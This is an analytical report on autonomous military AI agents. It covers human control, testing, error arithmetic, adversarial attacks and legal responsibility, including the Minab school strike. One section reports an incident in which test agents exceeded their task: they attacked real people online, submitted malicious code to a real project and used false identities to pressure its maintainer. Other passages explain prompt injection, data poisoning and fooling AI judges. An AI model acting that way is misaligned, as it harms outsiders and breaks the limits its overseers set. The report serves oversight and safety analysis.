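Changing the watch gives people rest, but each handover can lose some of what the outgoing officer understood. A 30-day month of eight-hour watches includes 89 handovers. If 99 per cent of that understanding were passed on each time, and nobody recovered the rest, only about 41 per cent would remain at the end. Real officers would relearn some of it, but mostly from the system's own records.

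People cannot supervise a system once they lose communication with it, yet ARI considers the ability to keep working without a link the strongest military argument for autonomy. Designers have to choose in advance what the system does when the link fails. Jamming would let an enemy disable a system designed to stop, or remove human supervision from one designed to continue. A compromise is to let the system keep watching and moving but have its permission to use force expire after a set time, though losing that permission could be disastrous for a base under attack.

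An officer who is alert, well briefed and connected can still have the wrong picture. The agent that defends an air base for a month, for example, moves sensors north on day three and thins out the southern defences on day nine. On day twenty, the officer on watch sees hardly any reports of drones in the south and concludes that the south is quiet, but there are few reports partly because there are few sensors. The agent plans from the same reports, so it moves still more equipment north. Its plan matches the officer's view, which makes the mistake harder to spot. Annett and Giordano warn about loops of this kind, in which staff infer the results of a decision from the data system that shaped it instead of observing them directly.

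To look for such gaps, officers at a headquarters could predict at the start of a watch what the system will do over the next few hours, then compare the prediction with what it does. Staff could also send out a patrol that the system hadn't requested. CSET recommends formal examinations for people who operate decision-support software in lethal operations, and regular recertification of their units. These measures are sensible, but an operator who has passed the examination may still not understand what a particular system has been doing over the past several days.

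### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Campaigners and governments began asking for "meaningful" human control because a person's mere presence guarantees little. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* gives the example of a supervisor whose machine works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. Defining what "meaningful" requires is harder, and later work often builds on the answer Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

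Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from theories of free will. People under the influence of a powerful drug cause their own actions, but they don't control them in the sense that matters for blame, because a good reason to stop might not change what they do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people can lack control over a machine in the same way, even if they press the button themselves. They propose two conditions for control, which they call tracking and tracing.

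*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, and would still do so if circumstances were different. If there were children at the target, for example, the system would have to detect them and hold back. A good record isn't enough to show this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably distinguished wolves from huskies, but only by detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

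*Tracing* means that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use. The full condition, quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, a study of doctors' attitudes to medical AI, requires this person to have a "proper moral understanding" of the system's actions. The person need not be in control at the last moment. For example, drunk drivers may be unable to avoid a crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink before driving.

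The shooting down of the Tornado fails the tracking test. The Patriot crew wanted to hit missiles, but the computer responded to a flight path and a missing signal, and a friendly plane could match both. The incident also fails the tracing test if no designer, commander or crew member understood that an ordinary descent might look like an attack. The crew probably didn't understand this, since the Ministry of Defence found that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

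The system in the strait shows how time affects the two conditions. Its commander wanted merchant ships to pass safely. If the system withdraws a convoy's scout drone as the convoy approaches, it fails to track that reason, even though it breaks no rule. Tracing might hold on day one, when the commander has just read the briefing and set the limits. By day six the commander no longer understands the system, although nobody has changed the limits. An ally has connected a new data source, and the officers on watch have inherited a judgment about fishing boats that none of them made.

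Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, much as pilots should check an aircraft before relying on it. Pilots can do this before take-off, but most officers in the strait take over a system that is already running, so they would need to repeat the check at each change of watch and after each new connection.

The theory doesn't settle whose reasons count or how reliably a system has to respond to them, so two governments could accept both conditions and still disagree about the same weapon. A system could also satisfy both while serving a terrible aim, which is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call meaningful control necessary but not sufficient. Neither condition requires a person to approve every shot, so a fast weapon with a narrow task can be under better control than a slow system, even if an officer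 approves each of the slow system's strikes.

### When waiting for approval costs lives

Waiting for human approval can be deadly when a defence has only seconds to react. Suppose that 40 attack drones arrive within two minutes, and two officers each need ten seconds to approve an interception. They can approve 24, so nobody has permission to stop the other 16. The Cipher Brief makes this argument for Ukraine's Octopus interceptors.

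The Patriot's record supports it too. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements with enemy missiles successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force allowed Patriot batteries to fire only with its specific permission, even in self-defence. Luckily, no more missiles came after that. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so in Hawley's view the decision took the Patriot out of the fight.

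The objection is right about these decisions, and control over them has to come mainly from limits that suit the surroundings. According to Hawley, the logic of the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There is little to hit by mistake at that altitude, but the Patriot worked in airspace full of friendly planes. Commanders could have reserved safe corridors for returning aircraft, as the Defense Science Board later recommended, or narrowed the criteria to weapons that Iraq was known to have.

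They could also have used automatic fire more sparingly. The board thought it suitable for heavy missile attacks, but the Patriots faced only nine missiles in 30 days. The emergency that justifies automatic fire lasted minutes, but the mode was in use for much longer. An officer could switch it on when an attack begins. If the first wave might come without warning, the system would need an automatic trigger, such as ten fast objects approaching at once. An enemy might then set off that trigger with decoys.

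Most decisions in a month-long defence are much slower. The base's commander can take half an hour to decide where to keep interceptors or whether to weaken the southern defences. The Cipher Brief recommends keeping human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions, and stating for each type of mission what role people have and which risks the force accepts. The agent could then shoot down incoming drones by itself and move patrols under supervision, but would need approval before weakening a sector. Because it might weaken the south one sensor at a time, the rule would have to apply to the total change since the last approval, and require new approval once the agent had removed, say, a fifth of the sensors.

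## Can such a system be tested well enough to be trusted?

A commander who lets an agent move patrols or shoot down drones without approving each action relies on a prediction of how it will behave, and that prediction comes mostly from tests. Armed forces have long experience of testing weapons, but they developed their methods for machines whose behavior changes little during a campaign.

### What a test result can support

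Engineers set out their reasons for trusting a system in an *assurance case*, which Richard and colleagues divide into three parts. The claim is what must be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what testers observed. The argument is the reasoning for why evidence gathered under test conditions supports a claim about the system in service.

Suppose the claim is that the system in the strait will spot at least 90 per cent of boats laying mines, and the evidence is that it spotted 97 out of 100 mock minelayers in an exercise. Anyone relying on that result must also show that the fielded system has the same software and sensors, that the weather is similar, and that real minelayers behave like the mock ones. If the exercise took place in June, under clear skies, with crews who made no effort to hide, the argument fails even if the testers counted correctly, because the result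 is poor evidence about an enemy in November fog.

Richard and colleagues think agents mainly damage this third part. A programme can pass every required test while its owners still have little basis for predicting what the system will do in the field.

### Eight assumptions behind military testing

Richard and colleagues found 240 testing practices in 26 public documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies. They counted a practice only if the document described what it examines, at what stage, and against what criterion. They then identified eight assumptions that these practices rely on. Properties such as lasting memory and the freedom to choose sources weaken all eight.

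| What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so a sample can stand for the rest | It devises new actions, and two that look alike can have very different consequences |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | It picks its own sources during the run |
| The connected systems and tools stay the same | Staff can add sources, tools or further agents after approval |
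| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Early variation affects every later step, and memory can link one trial to the next |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | It reorders priorities, which may be sensible or a drift away from the aim |
| Parts that work separately will work the same way together | Each agent receives text that another agent has just composed |
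| A person can understand the system and stop it in time | Speed, opacity and delegation reduce both understanding and time |

In one scenario, a system keeps a shared picture of the sea for a naval task group. Testers might want to know whether fog makes the picture worse, so they run the system in fog and in clear weather. But the system may query different sources in fog, and then they can't tell whether the weather or the choice of sources caused the difference. The system also carries its conclusions from one watch to the next, so after a month it may behave quite differently. Nothing prompts a new test, because nobody has changed the software.

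In another scenario, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance for a campaign. Each agent can produce a sound plan and pass its own test, even though the three plans make conflicting assumptions about where the force will be and when. The fault appears only when the orchestrator combines the plans. The obvious remedy is to test the whole system, but the results vary a lot from run to run. Richard and colleagues cite a review of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, which found that the reported effects of seven were smaller than this variation.

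In the third scenario, where the system reassigns army units, a tester can list every unit and data feed but not every way the system might use them. Seeing it make a few harmless moves in testing therefore gives little assurance that it won't reassign the unit protecting the main attack.

Human staffs break most of these assumptions too. Officers remember things, choose their own sources and reinterpret orders, and armies trust them without listing everything they might do. This is a fair objection to demanding complete predictability from agents. However, armies have centuries of experience of how officers fail, and even officers who trained together differ from one another, whereas copies of one model may all make the same mistake at the same time.

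Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from descriptions of tests and agents, and ran no tests. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems, and the public documents leave out much of what experienced testers do. The study is therefore good evidence of the assumptions behind published methods, but it can't show how badly those methods would fail with a particular system.

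### Claims that tests could still support

No available method can support a claim as broad as "This system is safe for command and control." Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims, and think evidence for several of them could become available as methods mature.

Testing could aim to show that the system works in a stated role under stated conditions. Developers of self-driving cars already list the roads, weather and speeds their software can handle. An armed force could list sea states, sensors and types of traffic in the same way, but unlike a self-driving car, its system would face an enemy trying to push it outside its approved conditions.

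Testing also depends on evaluators recognising when a system has reached a good result in a bad way. If the strait stays open for ten days, a test that measures only the outcome will miss the hour in which a convoy had no scout drone. People can't read every step of thousands of runs, so developers increasingly use AI models as judges. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a judge's rate of false positives by up to 90 per cent. They conclude that such judges are better suited to finding runs worth examining than to certifying a system.

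Testers can also measure how much a system's behaviour varies by running it many times from the same starting point, including the same memory, and recording the spread of results. Behaviour outside that spread during an operation is a reason to investigate. Finally, software can enforce rules on the most dangerous actions, as the checker in the strait does. Testers can then concentrate on whether those rules hold instead of trying to foresee every plan.

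### How small errors add up

If each step of a task succeeds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 steps of a 100-step task succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With a success rate of 99.9 per cent per step, the chance is about 90 per cent.

These figures are based on every error being fatal, but a system can often notice and correct a mistake. If it repairs nine out of ten errors before they do harm, a 99 per cent success rate is as good as 99.9 per cent without repairs.

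| Success per step | Errors repaired in time | 100 steps without lasting error | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% | Nine in ten | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | None | 90% | 37% |

The ability to recover from errors matters greatly in a long operation, but only some errors can be reversed. A system can recall a drone it sent to the wrong place, but it cannot undo a missile strike on the wrong ship.

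It also depends on the errors being independent of the checks. A second copy of the same model used as a checker may share the first copy's blind spots and catch only half of the mistakes instead of nine in ten. Richard and colleagues warn that fleets built on one or two underlying models can fail together for the same reason, and that testing a single system can't reveal this, so they suggest buying from different suppliers. Correlated errors can also make test results look better than they should. When errors cluster, more runs have none, so testers may see many perfect runs before one in which almost everything goes wrong.

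A month of operation can involve far more than 1,000 steps. An agent that takes one step a minute takes 43,200 in 30 days. To have a 90 per cent chance of finishing without a lasting error, it could make no more than about one such error per 410,000 steps.

Proving that a system is reliable over a month is harder still. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence that the chance of failure in a month is below 10 per cent would need 29 month-long runs without failure. If the chance of failure were 10 per cent, the probability of 29 successful runs would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 5 per cent. Testers could run 29 simulations at the same time, but a simulation is less like the strait than a sea trial would be. They might also have to restart the count after a substantial update to the model.

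### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known measure of how well AI handles long tasks is METR's *time horizon*. METR estimates how long a skilled person would take to do each task in a large set, then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

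METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can safely run unattended for 27 hours. METR would also count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Guarding a strait involves many repeated short tasks, but it also involves long chains of connected decisions, in which the judgment about fishing boats on day two still matters on day six.

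A 50 per cent success rate is also far too low for most uses of force, and horizons shrink quickly at higher rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 per cent but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. If the same ratio held today, a 27-hour horizon at 50 per cent would fall to about two and a half hours at 80 per cent. Extending Opus 4.5's curve to 99 per cent gives about seven seconds. That last figure is unreliable, since METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, partly because an accurate one would require many more tasks. Still, it shows that a 50 per cent horizon is little evidence of the reliability a commander needs.

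The tasks differ from those in war. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. In the November update, models were weaker on judgment than on checkable work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

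Even within AI companies, agents are more reliable at some tasks than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a horizon of a few hours on the company's real work. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

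Military decisions also involve an opponent, and there is much less data about them. CSET distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from those that depend on human interactions. A model can use data from thousands of flights to predict where a drone will be in ten seconds, but there are few wars from which it can learn what an admiral will do after losing a ship.

Agents may still become capable of long tasks. If the horizon keeps doubling at the same rate, it will pass 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time human work, before the end of 2027. But reliability tests would still have to catch up with tasks of that length.

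### An enemy who looks for the failures

The arithmetic above assumes that difficult situations turn up by chance, but an enemy can choose them. If a system fails in one situation out of 1,000, testers may record a success rate of 99.9 per cent, yet an enemy who discovers that situation can recreate it every time.

Decoys are the oldest method of deception, and they work on people too. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to mislead German intelligence about where they would land. But a decoy that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the others. An enemy who captures a drone can also test decoys on its software in private. After the attacks on Zaporizhzhia, for example, Ukrainian experts could read the target list on an unencrypted Russian computer.

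False sensor data can hide real objects or show ones that don't exist. A minelayer in the strait might broadcast a merchant ship's transponder signal while jamming hides it from one of the coastal radars. Comparing several kinds of sensor helps unless the enemy can deceive them all at once. The enemy can also influence what the system learns to treat as normal, for instance by sending harmless boats along the same route every night for a month before sending the boats that carry mines.

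Poisoned training data corrupts a model before the operation begins. If an enemy could slip mislabelled pictures into a training set, the model might learn to treat any vehicle with a certain marking as civilian. It could still score well in ordinary tests, because none of the test vehicles would carry the marking.

Agents that read text are also vulnerable because language models don't reliably separate information from instructions. A captured email or a web page can contain a hidden command that the agent follows. Richard and colleagues point out that checking the format of incoming data doesn't prevent this, because malicious text can be correctly formatted. An agent with lasting memory may also store false information from such text and use it days later. Testers can plant this kind of material and see what happens, but they can only try the tricks they think of.

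Models can also fail in unfamiliar surroundings even when no enemy interferes. ARI gives the example that a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do badly on images of Russia or Germany. The model may be just as confident when it is wrong, so an operator may get no warning.

### Agents that went beyond their task

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5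 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The conditions were unusual: AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking. Some instructions contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But the mistakes don't fully explain its behavior, because it also went beyond the task in some runs where it had everything it needed. A military agent built to attack networks would probably also need its safeguards against hacking switched off.

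AISI later replayed the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original run, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of them, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, although Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies.

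The incident shows that a capable agent can pursue an ordinary goal by means its owners never considered. AISI (2026) says this matters beyond testing because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision. The rate of ten runs in 122 doesn't predict how often a military system would behave this way, and AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

It also exposed weaknesses in the tests. AISI noticed the problem through general network security, because nothing was monitoring the runs for such behaviour in real time. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, so runs that were supposed to be separate influenced one another. Military exercises pose a further difficulty because they really are simulations, and a developer might dismiss bad behaviour in one because the model seemed to have detected that nobody would get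 hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against this, and they seem right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones could behave just as badly in a war.

### Approval in stages, with an expiry date

If tests before deployment can't show whether the system can be trusted, some of the evidence has to come from using it in service. The navy in the strait could begin by letting the system make plans that nobody carries out, and compare them with what its officers do. It could then let the system move drones with approval for each move, then without approval in one quiet area, and only later across the whole strait. Before each stage, the navy would decide which results would justify moving to the next stage and which would return the system to an earlier one.

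Approval would also need an expiry date. It might lapse after 30 days, or sooner if someone updates the model, adds an agent or connects an ally's aircraft. Richard and colleagues also suggest retesting when behaviour changes, even if the software hasn't. One way to detect such a change is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system, give it some of the information the working system receives, and compare their choices. Their choices should differ somewhat, because the working system has learned things since approval. Nobody yet knows how large a difference should trigger a retest or a shutdown.

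CSET recommends a continuous cycle in which units share performance data with testers and record incidents. ARI wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, with a document listing the training data, known failures and appropriate uses. Early certification gives the buyer the most power to demand changes, but it covers only the original version of an agent that changes in service, so an armed force would need both certification and continuous testing.

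Staged fielding has a large gap because a system can pass every stage in peacetime without meeting an enemy who is seriously trying to defeat it. Exercises against a skilled opposing team would help, but the first weeks of a war would still be a new test, so approvals granted in peacetime should probably expire when a war begins.

### Who does the testing?

All this takes skilled people who don't work for the programme they are judging. In the United States, much of the responsibility falls to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 to judge whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support, saying that the office duplicated other work. The order doesn't establish how many testers the office has in December 2026.

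The armed services have their own testers, and a smaller central office could concentrate on the most important programmes. But agents need repeated testing throughout their service, so each one requires more work than a weapon that is tested once. The Pentagon has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network. To keep that promise, it will need enough testers who are free to report bad results.

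### When waiting costs lives

Testing takes time, and people may die for lack of a working system. According to ARI, the Pentagon believes that moving slowly is worse than moving before safety questions are settled. Hegseth has called for adopting AI at "wartime speed".

Suppose a base-defence agent would save ten lives a month. Delaying it by six months for more testing would mean 60 more deaths. If the testing cuts the chance of an accident that kills 300 people from 30 per cent to 5 per cent, it saves 75 lives on average, so the delay is worthwhile. If it cuts the chance only to 15 per cent, it saves 45 on average, fewer than the delay loses. Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, and the delay might kill soldiers at the base while the accident might kill passengers on an airliner.

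The case for fielding a system quickly is strongest when a country is already under attack and the system has a narrow defensive task. Ukraine can't wait years for perfect evidence about an interceptor while drones hit its cities every night, and the attacks also provide realistic test data. The case is much weaker for an offensive agent in peacetime, or for one that could start a war by mistake.

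Fielding the system in stages avoids some of this choice. A force could use the agent to shoot down drones over a closed area now, while still testing whether it should decide where to weaken the defences. ARI warns that limits are harder to impose later, because programmes gain supporters during procurement and forces come to depend on the systems they field. Setting an expiry date at the start helps, because someone then has to produce new evidence to keep the system running.

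## Who is responsible when an autonomous operation goes wrong?

Even a well-tested system will sometimes kill the wrong people. Suppose the agent defending an air base shoots down an airliner on day 25, having received no instructions since day one. Its designers never foresaw the situation, its commander was asleep, and courts cannot punish software. Some philosophers argue that nobody would be responsible, a problem they call the responsibility gap.

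### How the gap argument works

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004, writing about learning machines in general. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used it to argue against autonomous weapons. Their combined argument has five steps.

1. A side fights justly only if somebody bears responsibility for the deaths it causes, above all those of civilians.
2. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control and foresee it.
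3. A machine that learns and chooses its own actions takes that control and foresight away from its designers and its commander.
4. The machine can't bear the responsibility itself, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible for the deaths it causes, and using it in war is wrong.

Sparrow defends the first step as the minimum respect owed to an enemy, and adds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who killed their family and why. Sparrow accepts that some accidents in war have no culprit, but objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody to hold responsible.

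In Sparrow's main example, an uncrewed aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow compares holding its designers responsible to holding parents responsible for children who have left home. The commander's orders influence the machine but don't determine what it does. Requiring human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects that requirement to be dropped under the same pressures that led to the weapon.

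Unlike this aircraft, the base-defence agent has no aims of its own. But it meets Matthias's weaker condition, because it adapts to its surroundings in ways that nobody can fully predict.

### Three replies

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, attack the third step with a comparison to child soldiers, which Sparrow also uses. Sparrow places child soldiers in a grey area between a tool and a responsible adult because they partly understand what they are doing. But Simpson and Müller think Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for killings by the children the group abducted and armed in central Africa. They argue that giving a deadly task to someone who isn't competent to do it is at least negligent, and that the same applies to officers and politicians who field an unfit machine.

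That reply is convincing when the people in charge knew, or should have known, that the machine wasn't good enough. It is less convincing when the machine passed demanding tests and then failed in a way nobody expected. Simpson and Müller illustrate such cases with a bridge. If an overweight lorry makes it collapse, the driver is to blame, and if the concrete contains too much sand, the engineer is. But if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps the bridge away, perhaps nobody is to blame, because building a stronger one would have wasted money. They call the required reliability a *tolerance level*, and argue that weapons could have one too.

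Drivers benefit from the bridge, but civilians living under a foreign country's weapons usually gain nothing from them and never agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller recognise this problem, and consider the fair distribution of risk more important than finding a culprit for every death. Their answer shifts much of the responsibility to the people who set the tolerance level before the weapon is used.

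Even rare errors add up over a long operation. If the agent mistakenly hits civilians or civilian property in one engagement out of 1,000, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error over 5,000 engagements is more than 99 per cent. The longer the operation runs, the surer its commander can be that a mistake will happen, even without being able to foresee which one. The second step of the gap argument may therefore hold for a particular death, but the commander still controls and foresees the risk, and can answer for accepting it.

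A third reply is to assign responsibility beforehand. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. The commander would decide in advance, with time to think, what the system may do, and would answer for the result. This suits operations that are too fast or too long for a person to follow. But a directive may not cover what actually happens. A patient may get an illness that their directive doesn't mention, and the limits in the strait didn't cover the convoy's scout drone.

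These replies make it hard to claim that an autonomous weapon necessarily leaves nobody responsible. But whether anyone is held to account still depends on investigators, courts and governments. The Minab school strike of 2026 shows how difficult it can be to hold anyone to account even when people make every formal decision.

### What is known about the Minab strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công* gives the local prosecutor's count of 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Of the dead pupils, 73 were boys, although early reports said the school was for girls.

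The evidence that American forces struck the school is strong. Video shows a Tomahawk missile hitting the naval base next door that day, and only the United States is known to have used Tomahawks in the war. Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that within a week, American military investigators thought their own side was probably responsible. In May, Admiral Cooper of US Central Command linked the damage to an American attack when speaking to Congress. The US government has still not formally accepted responsibility.

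Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reports that a general from outside Central Command would lead the investigation. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg reported that the main report was nearly finished and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November (summarised in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). The report was still unpublished on 27 November, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026).

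Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), whose sources took part in the investigation. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from the early weeks of the war, adds some details. Together they suggest that fault may lie at the following points.

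| Stage | What reportedly went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence database | The entry still described the building as part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, though a wall had separated the two by about 2016 | The Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Analyst's note, 2019 | An analyst recorded changes at the site in a system with no connection to the main targeting database | Whoever was responsible for linking the systems |
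| Choosing targets | Staff fed the old entry into Maven, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day | Central Command's targeting staff |
| Checking the target | Officers set the coordinates without checking them against recent images | The same staff and their supervisors |
| Civilian-harm review | No specialist examined the site, after cuts had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one | Hegseth, who made the cuts, and planners who left the team out |
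| Legal review and approval | Lawyers and commanders probably saw a file that called the building military | The lawyers, the commanders, and those who set the deadline |

It is not clear that anyone knowingly ignored a warning. The 2019 note may never have reached the people choosing targets, in which case the fault lies more with the disconnected databases than with any officer. It is also unclear whether a civilian-harm review would have noticed the school.

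### Did AI cause it?

The officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. Nobody has explained why they expected this. Target lists that used to take hours to prepare took several minutes, and commanders wanted more than 1,000 targets hit on the first day.

Palantir replies that it isn't responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. People familiar with its contracts agree that the government is mainly responsible for the data. Palantir has since added a function that looks for inconsistencies and has reportedly caught some. Such a check was therefore possible, but this doesn't show that Palantir had promised one.

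Maven included Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (March 2026) judged Claude unlikely to have been the main cause.

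None of this establishes that AI caused the strike. Mistaken strikes also happen without AI, as in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. If the officials are right, Maven may have contributed without malfunctioning, because people skipped a check that they thought the software was doing. A published log of who opened the target file, what they saw and how long they spent on it would help settle the question.

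### Was anyone guilty of a crime?

The law of war requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military. According to Just Security, that duty is hard to reconcile with using years-old data about a fixed building when commercial satellite images showed a school. However, the United States considers an attack lawful if it rests on a reasonable, good-faith belief about the target, so under that standard the legality of this attack depends largely on whether the belief was reasonable.

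Breaking that duty isn't automatically a crime. In *The Iranian School Strike*, Rona (2026) distinguishes in general terms between violations of the law of war and war crimes. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilian objects intentionally. The United States hasn't joined the court, but its allies use these tests. Just Security concludes that a mistake caused by an old database entry falls well short of intent.

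Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, knowingly taking an unjustified risk, could be enough for a war crime. Kumar argues that it could in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (2026), citing the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. American military law usually takes "wilfully" to mean deliberately. Cox finds in *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) that tribunals have accepted recklessness only under limited conditions. In *The Attack on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz* (Opinio Juris, 2020), Cox denies that recklessness is enough to make a targeting mistake a war crime.

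In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had attacked the school while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission also said that American forces had relied on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site. The officials' account of an old database entry doesn't mention that intelligence. The mission's findings aren't legally binding, and the White House rejected them, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

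A criminal court would need more than the mission's finding, because it convicts individuals rather than countries. If the analyst knew that the building had changed and the officer who chose it as a target did not, the military as a whole had the information, but perhaps nobody was reckless. This looks very much like a responsibility gap, even though people made all the decisions. AI agents could widen the gap by storing information that no officer has read.

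### Command responsibility and neglect of duty

A commander can also be guilty of failing to stop or punish subordinates' crimes. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible if they had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known in the circumstances that they were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps. Just Security applies a stricter test, requiring that the commander knew or consciously disregarded clear information, but the statute uses that test only for civilian superiors.

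Even the looser test is hard to apply to Minab, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. If no officer had criminal intent, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. The problem is worse with an autonomous system, because software can't commit a crime. A court could treat the agent as if it were a soldier, but that would be a large extension of the law.

Dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the American military code might be easier to prove. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it, but not that the person intended to hit a school. Article 92 covers only people in uniform, so it doesn't apply to a defence secretary who cut the review team or a contractor who designed the software.

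### States and manufacturers

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no one has identified the officer at fault. Kumar explains that if the Minab strike broke the law of war, the United States owes full reparation. Holding the state responsible also avoids the question of who is responsible for a machine's actions, because an agent that a state's forces deploy acts for that state.

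Compensation is hard to collect because states are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts for what their armed forces do. Families of the Minab victims have sued the United States in Tehran, where the first hearing took place in late November, but the US government is unlikely to pay an Iranian judgment. Iran also says it is taking legal action in the United States and four European countries.

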